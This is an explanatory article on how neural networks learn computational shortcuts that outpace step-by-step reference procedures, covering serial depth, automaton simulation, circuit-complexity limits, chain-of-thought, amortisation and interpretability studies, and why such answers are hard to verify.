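# Computational shortcuts learned by neural networks, and why their answers are hard to check

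## What a learned shortcut is and how its savings are counted

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Trained networks can sometimes answer a question in a few steps when every method that people can follow and check takes very many. Researchers study when these shortcuts can exist and whether training finds them. They also have to deal with the problem that nobody may be able to read through a full justification of the answer. This research grew out of work on debate, a scheme for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a weaker judge.

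A clerk can total a column of 1,024 entries, each +1 or −1, by adding them one at a time. This takes 1,023 additions, each simple enough for a second clerk to check. But the total depends only on how many entries of each kind there are, not on their order. If 530 entries are +1, the other 494 are −1 and the total is 36. In general, p entries of +1 give a total of 2p − 1,024. A device that could find p by reading the whole column at once would then need only one line of arithmetic to get the total.

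The clerk's method is a *reference procedure*, a step-by-step method for solving a problem in which a person could check each step. It takes T steps, here 1,023. A *learned shortcut* is a computation that a network learns in training and that always or usually gives the reference procedure's answer in t steps, where t is much smaller than T. Some reference procedures include steps that require judgement rather than arithmetic, such as deciding whether a medical study has a clear flaw in its method. Complexity theorists represent these steps with a *human-judgement oracle*, a black box that returns a person's verdict on one small question in one step.

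### What happens inside a network

Counting saves a human clerk no work, because the clerk still has to go down the whole column, but it can save a network a lot of work because of how networks compute.

A network's adjustable numbers are its *weights*. Training runs the network on examples and shifts the weights slightly each time, so that the output moves towards the right answer. The weights are arranged in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*, and it goes through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard.

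Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer's attention layers combine information from different positions in the input, and the layers between them work on each position separately. One attention layer can average all 1,024 entries of the column at once, and multiplying that average by 1,024 gives the count. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) describe this construction for a similar problem, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. Attention counts the ones, and the next stage converts the count into "odd" or "even". They call a network's solution a shortcut when its depth grows more slowly than the length of the sequence.

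A language model produces one token per forward pass, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a transformer, this text is the only route by which a result from a late layer can get back to an early one. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows must therefore go through the text.

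Counting only the computation in a single pass leaves out the computation used in training. *Amortisation* means doing a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later answer takes little. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives an example in which a trained network proposes solutions to a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. The blog post *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022) contrasts this with direct optimisation, which solves each new case from scratch. A direct method can use more computing time to search further on a hard case, whereas an amortised method relies on a learned map from questions to answers, which is only as reliable as its generalisation beyond the training examples.

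### Four units of saving

"Fewer steps" is ambiguous until one says which steps, and the literature on networks means at least four different things by it.

*Serial depth* is the number of steps that must come one after another, however much happens in parallel. *Total work* is the number of elementary operations, including the parallel ones. *Parallel Algorithms*, by Blelloch and Maggs, introduces both measures with the example of adding up a list of numbers. A running sum adds one number at a time. The pairing method adds neighbouring pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and continues until one number remains. Sixteen numbers take 15 additions either way, but the pairing method needs only four rounds. For the column of 1,024, it needs ten rounds and still takes 1,023 additions, so it cuts serial depth by a factor of about a hundred without changing total work.

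Reducing depth can increase the total work. Suppose the clerk needs the running total at every row, not just the sum at the bottom. Adding down the column produces all of these totals along the way. A parallel method gets them in ten rounds. In the first round, each row adds in the value one place above it, in the second the value two places above, then four, then eight, and so on. Nearly every row needs an addition in nearly every round, so the parallel method takes many more additions in total than going down the column.

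| Method for 1,024 entries | Serial depth | Total work (additions) | Gives every running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry after another | 1,023 | 1,023 | yes |
| Adding in pairs | 10 | 1,023 | no |
| Doubling the distance each round | 10 | 9,217 | yes |

Whether the third method is faster in practice depends on the machine. Blelloch, Dhulipala and Sun (2023) state in *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* that the running time on P processors is at least the total work divided by P, and at least the serial depth. On eight processors, the doubling method needs at least 1,153 time steps, more than one clerk working alone would need.

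Serial depth is the measure that matters most for what a network can do in one pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count it by breaking the network into operations on at most two numbers and finding the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. If each unit in a layer multiplies four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function, the layer contributes one step for the multiplications, two for adding the products in pairs and one for the function. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion weights, the longest chain between one token and the next is at most 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps. These figures are upper bounds, because another arrangement of the same computation might be shallower, and finding the shallowest is intractable in general.

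The ceiling has not risen much. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) applied a closely related measure to models with public weights and found that it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. They also cite OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's present frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If newer models do more without writing it down, longer passes are probably not the main reason. That could change with designs that feed a model's internal state back into it without turning it into words, which Sheffield and colleagues expect could greatly raise the depth.

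A third unit is the number of *positions or cases examined*, such as the chess positions a program looks at before it moves or the candidate divisors it tries on a number. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on about 15 billion evaluations of chess moves by Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible continuations. At 50 milliseconds each, the evaluations add up to roughly 8,864 days of computing on a single processor, a plain case of amortisation. The trained network scores each legal move, about thirty on average, and plays the best without looking further ahead. It examines fewer positions than a search would, but it doesn't necessarily do less arithmetic, because each score takes a pass through a network of up to 270 million weights. Ruoss and colleagues set aside the question of computational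 efficiency.

Finally, a language model can save *written tokens*. When asked for the total of the column, it could write out 1,023 intermediate sums or give the answer immediately. Each token requires a forward pass, so a shorter text usually means less work and less serial depth too. It also leaves less for a reader to check. The other three savings don't necessarily have this effect. For example, a program can cut its serial depth by adding in pairs and still print every sum.

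### How large the gap can be

Suppose a reference procedure takes T = 10¹² steps. At one step per second, a person would need about 31,700 years to check it. If a shortcut takes t = 10⁶ steps, the same person could follow it in under twelve days, provided its steps made sense to a person. Here T = t², which is a *polynomial gap*, meaning that T grows as a fixed power of t. In an *exponential gap*, T multiplies by a constant factor each time t increases by one. If T = 2ᵗ, for example, a 40-step shortcut replaces a reference procedure of about 10¹² steps.

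Summing the column of plus and minus ones takes 2¹⁰ − 1 consecutive additions if done one at a time, but only ten rounds if done by pairing. The gap in serial depth is exponential, although the total work is the same. A fairly modest trick can therefore produce an exponential gap in one unit.

Polynomial gaps can be very large here, although complexity theorists tend to treat them as mild because any fixed power eventually falls behind an exponential as inputs grow. The definition does not limit the power, and the researchers on debate who raised the problem had in mind gaps such as T = t¹⁰⁰, where two steps of the shortcut correspond to about 10³⁰ steps of the reference procedure. Even the milder figure of 10¹² steps is out of reach for written reasoning. If those steps had to come strictly one after another and no shallower method existed, Gemma 3 27B would have to write at least about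 86 million tokens to complete them.

### The older meaning of "shortcut"

Most of the machine-learning literature uses "shortcut" differently. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. In one example, a network recognised cows on grassland but missed them elsewhere because it relied on the grass. Another network detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, then did badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal marker on the scan, and used each hospital's share of pneumonia patients to predict the disease. Such failures appear when inputs are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the examples the network trained on.

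That definition does not depend on the number of steps. A network that detects grass instead of cows may need just as many layers, but it uses the wrong evidence. The formula 2p − 1,024, by contrast, uses all of the relevant evidence and gives the right answer for every column.

Yet a network can take both kinds of shortcut at once. Suppose it must decide whether the number of +1 entries is odd, and it trains on columns filled by coin tosses. The count then averages 512 and lies between 464 and 560 in more than 99 columns out of 100. A network that counts the entries and has only learned from examples which counts are odd will have seen almost no examples to help it with a count of 900. The reference procedure avoids this problem because it only flips a two-position switch at every +1. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in trained transformers, which were less accurate on counts that had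 been rare in training. In their account, a computational shortcut that a network has only partly learned can also be a shortcut in the older sense.

### Three ways of trusting an answer

Anyone who wants to be sure of the column's total can add the numbers again. Replaying the reference procedure like this is the most direct way to check an answer, and it requires no trust in the person or system that produced it. By definition, it takes T steps.

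Sometimes an answer comes with a *certificate*, extra information that lets a checker confirm it quickly. To show that 8,051 is not prime, a person trying the primes in order would find a divisor on the twenty-third attempt, but someone given the number 83 needs only one division, since 83 × 97 = 8,051. For the product of two twelve-digit primes, trying every whole number in order would take at least a hundred billion divisions, while checking the certificate would still take one. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, uses its title as the name for programs that supply a certificate with every output, so that the user can check the result without trusting the program.

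Certificates work just as well when an AI system produced the answer. The Jacobian conjecture, a claim in algebra, held that every polynomial map meeting a certain condition has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work leading to it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They needed the map's formula but not an account of how the system had found it.

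Many answers have no short certificate. For example, no certificate for the column's total would let the checker skip an entry, because a single unread entry could change the sum by two.

The remaining evidence is that the source has been right before on questions whose answers became known, which is weaker. A thousand correct answers in a row are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with an error rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, and that holds only if the next question comes from the same pool as the thousand. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* mentions a routine in LEDA, a library of algorithms, that contained an error found only after years of intensive use. According to the same page, testing requires inputs with known solutions, which are often scarce because people write programs for problems they cannot easily solve otherwise.

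When T reaches 10¹², replaying is no longer practical, but the other two methods do not depend on T in the same way. The time needed to check a certificate depends on the certificate, so a proposed divisor takes no longer to test if it took years to find. A track record needs outcomes, which can sometimes be observed without running the reference procedure. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's temperature can be compared with a thermometer reading tomorrow. Answers are hard to check when there is neither a certificate nor an outcome to wait for. The known answers to such questions come from running the reference procedure on cases short enough to finish, so the track record covers small cases, while the network's users mostly want answers to large ones.

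## Theory: when a shorter computation can exist

Answers that nobody can check are a practical problem only if some shortcuts have t far below T. Liu and colleagues proved that such shortcuts exist for the procedures carried out by a *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next input. If q is the state, σ the input and δ the rule, then qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ). A light switch is an automaton with two states, and a Rubik's Cube is one with a state for each arrangement of its coloured squares. The reference procedure starts from a known state and applies the rule T times, once per input.

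Liu and colleagues require a shortcut to give the same states as this procedure on every input sequence. A limit on depth alone would still allow networks too large to build. One layer could hold a table with the answer to every possible sequence, but for 100 on/off inputs the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰. Splitting 10,000 inputs into 100 blocks and giving each block its own layer doesn't help, because every layer needs a table of that size. They therefore look for shortcuts whose width stays below a fixed power of T and of the numbers of states and inputs.

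### Combining moves instead of following them

Suppose three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row and someone shuffles them eight times. A spectator finds the final order by following the eight shuffles one after another. A network can instead combine the shuffles themselves, because any two consecutive shuffles have the same effect as a single one. One can write each shuffle as the order it makes out of ABC: BAC swaps the two cups on the left, ACB swaps the two on the right, and BCA moves the left-hand cup to the right-hand end. A left swap turns ABC into BAC, and a right swap then turns that into BCA, so together they move the left-hand cup to the right-hand end.

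| Stage | Shuffles left to combine |
|---|---|
| Start | BAC, ACB, BCA, BAC, ACB, BAC, BCA, BCA |
| After round 1 | BCA, CBA, CAB, CAB |
| After round 2 | ACB, BCA |
| After round 3 | CBA |

The spectator sees the cups pass through BAC, BCA, CAB, ACB, ABC, BAC and ACB before they reach the same final order, CBA. But the four combinations in the first round don't depend on one another, so a network can do them all at once. It needs three rounds for eight shuffles and twenty for a million.

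The same method works for every finite automaton. Instead of a shuffle, the network stores a list of the state the machine would move to from each state it might be in. An attention layer brings two lists together, and the next stage merges them into one. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer built this way needs depth proportional only to log T, and that its width need not grow with T.

Merging in pairs reduces serial depth but increases total work. Following one state through one input takes one lookup, while merging two lists takes one lookup for every state. For an automaton with 120 states and 1,024 inputs, the reference procedure makes 1,024 lookups in a row. Merging in pairs makes 1,023 × 120 = 122,760 lookups in ten rounds, and more if the network also has to output every intermediate state.

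### Automata that need only a fixed number of layers

Some automata need fewer than log T rounds. The odd-or-even problem needs only one transformer layer, in which attention averages the entries to count the ones and the next stage reduces the count modulo 2. This works at any length because the order of the ones doesn't matter.

The number of layers stays fixed as sequences grow, but the layer must get larger and more precise. With 1,024 entries, the next stage must sort 1,025 possible counts into odd and even. The averages for neighbouring counts differ by only 1/1,024, so the network needs about ten binary digits to tell them apart. A single layer can also involve several sequential steps. If each operation can take only two numbers, summing 1,024 entries still takes ten rounds.

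A memory cell that inputs can overwrite is just as easy for a transformer to simulate. Its content depends only on the latest write, which attention can find in one layer.

Two counters are enough to track three shuffled cups if the second uses the value of the first, even though the order of the shuffles matters. A left swap followed by a right swap turns ABC into BCA, while the reverse order gives CAB. Every shuffle of three cups is a rotation of the row by zero, one or two places, with or without a left swap after it. The first counter records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. The second adds up the rotations modulo 3, counting a rotation backwards whenever the number of earlier swaps is odd, because a swap reverses the direction of any rotation that follows. In the example above, the eight shuffles add 0, +1, +1, 0, +1, 0, −1 and −1 to the second counter, for a total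 of one rotation, and the number of swaps is five, which is odd. Rotating ABC once gives BCA, and a left swap turns that into CBA, the order the spectator saw.

An automaton is *solvable* if it can be split in this way into counters and memory cells, each of which feeds only later ones. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 guarantees that the number of stages depends on the number of states and not on T. Liu and colleagues use this to derive, for each solvable automaton, a transformer whose depth does not grow with T.

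A fixed depth can still be large. Liu and colleagues' general bound on the depth grows as |Q|² log |Q|, where |Q| is the number of states. For ten states that is about 332, taking the logarithm to base 2 and ignoring constant factors. Merging in pairs would need that many rounds only for sequences of about 10¹⁰⁰ inputs, so pairing has the better guarantee at any realistic length. Particular automata can need far fewer layers than the general bound. For a robot that steps left or right along a corridor and stays put when it meets a wall, Liu and colleagues found a two-layer construction that works for any corridor length and any sequence length. It finds the last time the robot was at a wall and counts steps from there.

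### Why five cups are different

Five cups have 120 arrangements. A counter can again record whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which leaves the 60 shuffles made of an even number of swaps. No counter can split those further, and the automaton built from them is the smallest that is not solvable.

The reason is that a sequence of shuffles can act as a logical AND. The sequence performs shuffle a, then shuffle b, then undoes a, then undoes b. If either a or b is "do nothing", everything cancels and the cups return to where they began. If both are real shuffles, some cups may end up displaced, so a displacement shows that a and b were both present. With three cups, the result is always a rotation, and two rotations used in a new sequence of this kind cancel completely, so the ANDs can't be nested further. With five cups, a and b can be chosen so that the result is a shuffle of the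 same type as a and b, which can then be used in another AND, and so on to any depth. In 1986 David Barrington used this to rewrite logical formulas as sequences of five-cup shuffles. Each level of the formula multiplies the length by at most four, so a formula ten levels deep becomes at most about a million shuffles.

The complexity class NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of layers, with a polynomial number of gates, when a gate may take any number of inputs and check whether most of them are on. Everything in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. If a network of fixed depth could follow five cups through any number of shuffles, Barrington's rewriting would put every problem in NC¹ into TC⁰, and the two classes would be equal. Most complexity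 theorists believe they are not. Liu and colleagues conclude that, unless TC⁰ = NC¹, no transformer can follow a non-solvable automaton at all lengths with fixed depth, width polynomial in T, and numerical precision that grows only as log T.

That result applies to sequences of unlimited length. It does not rule out that a network with several dozen layers could merge a million shuffles in twenty rounds, provided each round takes only a layer or two.

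### What one pass cannot do, and how writing helps

The same circuit classes also limit what a transformer can do in a single forward pass on any problem. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of this field, places essentially all known results for transformers without written reasoning inside TC⁰. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that published analyses put state-space models such as Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, in the same class. The limit is tighter for transformers of fixed depth that use numbers of fixed precision. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues (2024) show that these stay inside AC⁰, a class of fixed-depth circuits whose gates can't count, so the circuits can't determine whether a long input has an odd or even number of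 1s.

The more serious limits concern problems that seem to need a long chain of steps under any method. One example is repeated squaring, in which each term is the remainder after squaring the previous term and dividing by a fixed number. Starting from 2 with a divisor of 8,051, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 1,128, 326 and so on. For a large divisor whose prime factors are secret, nobody knows a way to reach the millionth term much faster than by doing a million squarings. Another example is evaluating an arbitrary logical circuit gate by gate. If these problems lie outside TC⁰, no fixed-depth network of reasonable width can solve them in one pass for inputs of every length.

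A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps. To follow five cups, it writes down the arrangement after each shuffle, so each forward pass has only one shuffle to apply. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal found that writing steps adds little power when their number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, but adds real power on sequential problems when it is proportional to the length itself. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* collects the known results, which rest on slightly different idealisations of attention.

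| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Problems in TC⁰ only |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰, in the best-studied model |
| Proportional to n | Every problem solvable in time proportional to n, and none that needs more than about n² |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. The paper proves that if a model exceeds the ceiling, the extra accuracy depends on the content of the text it writes, and filler of the same length would not provide it. It also proves that no shallow computation could have produced even approximately the same text. On such tasks, someone auditing the model's answers therefore knows that the serial work passed through the text. But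 the theorems do not require the text to be legible or honest, so the work may be in a form people can't follow.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

The limits on five cups depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which nobody has proved, and in 2026 AI systems overturned several long-standing beliefs about which problems are hard. In October, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the belief that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes time exponential in the number of its variables. Many other hardness results depended on it, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. But the hypothesis concerned the total work needed for a search problem, so refuting it does not settle how many layers a circuit needs to follow five cups.

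In November OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P ≠ NP conjecture. Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes, the kind at issue here. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, also from November, still treats TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ as the standard conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Fortnow's index of the results OpenAI had released by 7 October, lists none on this question under theoretical computer science.

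A proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would need methods that nobody seems to have yet. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that no explicit lower bound is known for TC⁰ circuits beyond a small constant depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a major open problem to find a function that needs more than polynomially many gates even with two layers. This was the position in early December 2026 and could change quickly. If someone instead proved TC⁰ = NC¹, fixed-depth shortcuts would become possible for every finite automaton, although problems such as circuit evaluation might still have none.

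### Saving total work by preparing in advance

Total work can fall too, most obviously when someone finds a better algorithm. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications by the school method. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4. With T = n³ and t = n^(9/4), T is roughly t^(4/3), a polynomial gap. The lower bound in the proof also rules out general methods with a smaller exponent, including any that a network might learn.

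Work done in advance can reduce the work per question even when the problem has no structure to exploit. *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) gives the classic example, from code-breaking. A function f encrypts a fixed message under a given key and trims the result to the length of a key, so it maps keys to keys. Computing f takes one step, but finding a key that produces a given value seems to require trying keys until one fits, which takes up to N steps if there are N possible keys. A table of all the answers would reduce this to one step but would need N entries.

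Hellman's method lies between the two. It starts from a key, applies f repeatedly to form a chain, and stores only the first and last values. For example, let f(x) be the remainder of x² + 1 after division by 23. Starting from 2, the chain runs 2, 5, 3, 10, 9, and the table stores the pair (2, 9). To find a number that f sends to 3, the method first checks whether 3 is a stored endpoint. It is not, so the method applies f to get 10, then again to get 9, which is an endpoint. It then returns to the start of that chain, 2, and applies f until it reaches 3. The value just before 3 is 5, and applying f confirms the answer, since 5² + 1 = 26 leaves a remainder of 3.

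Chains tend to run into one another, and from that point on they cover the same keys. Hellman calculated that a table stops being worth enlarging once the number of chains times the square of their length reaches N. For N = 10¹² this allows 10,000 chains of 10,000 steps. After overlaps, such a table covers about 80 million keys, or one in 12,500, so the method needs about 10,000 tables, each with a different way of trimming the encrypted message. The totals are then:

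| Method, for N = 10¹² | Preparation (steps) | Stored entries | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every key | none | 1 | up to 10¹² |
| Full table | 10¹² | 10¹² | 1 |
| Hellman's tables | 10¹² | 10⁸ | about 10⁸ |

At a million steps a second, trying every key takes up to eleven and a half days, while Hellman's method takes about 100 seconds. False alarms, in which a chain leads to an endpoint but doesn't contain the key, can add up to 50% to that time. In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Oechslin later halved the number of calculations.

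The preparation takes more computation than the search it replaces if there is only one question, so it saves work only when there are many. With 10,000 questions, preparation and lookup together average about 2 × 10⁸ steps per question. Hellman calculated that a machine to break the Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher with 2⁵⁶ keys, would cost about $4 million and need roughly a year of preparation. It would then solve 100 problems a day at around $10 each, compared with $5,000 each by exhaustive search.

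Some keys are not in any chain. If the 10,000 tables overlap at random, they contain about 55 per cent of all keys, and three times as many tables would contain about 91 per cent. In a small trial with 1,024 keys, Hellman's 20 tables contained 81.3 per cent.

Training a network is also amortisation, with the weights in place of the tables. Hellman's preparation has to visit every key that the tables can later recover, but a network can answer questions that never came up in training, because it exploits regularities in the problem. Exploiting them can save far more computation than Hellman's method saves on a function that behaves like a random one. For the same reason, nobody can work out in advance which questions the network will get right, whereas Hellman could estimate his tables' coverage.

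Errors are also easier to catch with Hellman's tables than with a neural network. Applying f once shows whether a candidate key is right, so if the key is missing from the tables, the search returns no answer instead of a wrong one. A network always produces an output, and many questions people want to ask it have no such test.

No amount of training can get a network past the limits on serial depth and let it solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass. This is because the class TC⁰ already allows a different circuit for each input length and puts no limit on the effort of finding it.

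### Usual inputs and worst inputs

Complexity theory mostly counts the steps needed for the hardest input of each length, but a learned shortcut may be right only on most inputs, which can take far fewer steps. Suppose five cups go through a million moves, each equally likely to be a shuffle or a reset that returns the cups to their starting order. Only the moves since the last reset matter. A network that looks at the last twenty moves will find a reset in all but about one sequence in a million, and it can then give the right answer with a small, fixed number of layers. On a sequence without resets, the task is as hard as in the worst case, and this network will almost certainly be wrong. A thousand random tests would have less than one chance in a thousand of exposing the flaw.

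He and colleagues separate tasks along these lines. They call a task inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right, though one might still get nearly all of them right. The cups task with resets is inherently serial if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. They call a task maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on typical inputs.

If NC¹ is not contained in TC⁰, random sequences of the 60 even shuffles of five cups, without resets, are maximally serial. The best accuracy in one pass is then about 1 in 60 once sequences are long enough. Part of the reason is that a hard sequence can be made to look random without changing the final order of the cups. This is done by inserting a random shuffle and then its reverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, and merging each inserted shuffle with the original one next to it. A shallow method that worked on nearly all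 random sequences would therefore also work on the hardest ones.

Many practical problems appear closer to the cups with resets. Fortnow observes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P ≠ NP could be true while logic solvers and neural networks do perfectly well on the cases people care about. Such a heuristic can be fast because it skips work that only rare inputs require. When a conventional solver meets one of these inputs, it usually keeps running or gives up, so the user can tell. A neural network's forward pass uses the same number of layers for every input of a given length, so its running time doesn't show whether the input needed the skipped work.

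All of these constructions show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees that a breakdown into counters and memory cells exists but doesn't show how to find it, and some related problems about automata are extremely hard in the worst case. There was therefore no theoretical reason to expect ordinary training to succeed, but Liu and colleagues found that it often did.

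## Experiments on small networks trained on tasks with a known procedure

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata, including the odd-or-even switch, the robot in the corridor and the shuffling of five cups. Each network received a sequence of 100 random inputs and had to give the automaton's state after each input. The training examples contained only inputs and correct states, with no information about counters or merging. The networks had between 1 and 16 layers. For every automaton, the best network was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences of the same kind.

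Memorisation can't explain this result, since each network was trained on at most a million sequences, a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The networks can't have applied the rule once per layer either, because sixteen layers would have reached only the sixteenth input.

The trained networks resembled the theoretical constructions in some ways. They needed more layers for automata in which the order of the moves matters. In the corridor task, some attention heads in the fourth layer attended to the last time the robot had stood at the left or right wall, the same information that the hand-built two-layer solution uses. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the networks carry out their constructions in full.

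The 99 per cent figure comes from the best of 20 training runs. Other runs with the same settings stalled or lost accuracy they had already reached. Ordinary training can find these shortcuts, but it doesn't do so reliably. Transformers sometimes found no good solution when Liu and colleagues made the five-cup examples less informative by withholding more and more of the states. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one input at a time and updates a memory, stayed accurate on the same examples. Its design already matches the reference procedure, so it has less to learn.

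### Telling which method a network uses

Several computations could produce the same correct states. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside models that track shuffles of three or five objects to find out which computation the models use. In most experiments, they started with Pythia-160M, a 160-million-weight language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on 900,000 sequences of 100 shuffles.

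One of their tests is *probing*, in which a small extra model, the probe, learns to read the current order of the objects from the numbers inside one layer. If the model applied one shuffle per layer, the probe would succeed at one more position with each layer, whereas if the model merged neighbouring shuffles, it would succeed at twice as many positions with each layer.

| Layers passed | Readable positions out of 100, one shuffle per layer | Readable positions out of 100, merging |
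|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 7 | 7 | 100 |

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues added a test called *activation patching*. They ran the model on a sequence, then ran it again with a different first shuffle, which changes the final order. During the second run, they overwrote the internal values at the early positions of one layer with those from the first run. If the answer switches back, it still depended on those values at that layer. Under merging, the effect of the first shuffle moves towards the end of the sequence in jumps that double in length, so they have to overwrite a stretch that doubles with every layer.

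Both tests showed the doubling pattern. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation. They also found no model that solved the whole task in a fixed number of layers, even for three objects, where two counters would be enough.

Some of the models used one of those counters. In their early layers, certain attention heads picked out the shuffles that amount to an odd number of swaps, and the model worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. This halves the number of possible final orders, from six to three for three objects and from 120 to 60 for five. The model then used merging to determine which of the remaining orders was the final one. When Li and colleagues patched the early positions in the middle layers of such a model, they recovered the final order except for its odd-or-even part.

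Chance strongly influences which method a model learns. Two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples could produce different methods. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two. Pythia models mostly learned pure merging if they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the version with the counter if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also steer models towards the counter by first training them only on the odd-or-even question. The tests cannot prove that a model uses merging, because a model doing something more complicated might also show the doubling pattern that merging must produce.

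### Adding by rotation

A person could check a merged shuffle because it is still a shuffle. Other networks compute intermediate values that have no counterpart in the reference procedure. Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out in detail how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023).

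The network turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles. In a simpler example that uses remainders after division by 7, the circle has seven positions about 51.4 degrees apart. Adding 5 and 4 means turning 257.1 degrees and then 205.7 degrees, about 462.9 degrees in total. Subtracting a full circle of 360 degrees leaves 102.9 degrees, which is position 2, the correct remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

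The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. It can get both values for the sum by multiplying and adding the values for the parts:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 5 and 4, the first line gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1 because the angle is zero. On a large circle its neighbours score almost as much, so the network does the same calculation with several clock hands that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. Here are the scores for 5 + 4 with one hand that goes round once every seven numbers and another that turns twice as fast:

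| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hand | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Fast hand | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Adding a second hand increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers and only the slow hand, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used hands at five speeds. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

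Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds made the network clearly worse. Keeping only the five speeds reduced its loss (the measure of error that training minimises) by 70 per cent, because the other parts had only been adding noise.

This network saves few if any steps, because a person would only add the two numbers and subtract 113 at most once. It is relevant here because training produced a method that someone who knew only the ordinary procedure would never have guessed. Someone who looked inside the network for that addition and subtraction would not have found them.

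The rotation method also developed well before tests could detect it. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon memorised the answers to all of them. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data and then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues traced the rotation method back to about pass 1,400, but the jump came later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Networks trained without this penalty or a similar one never made the jump.

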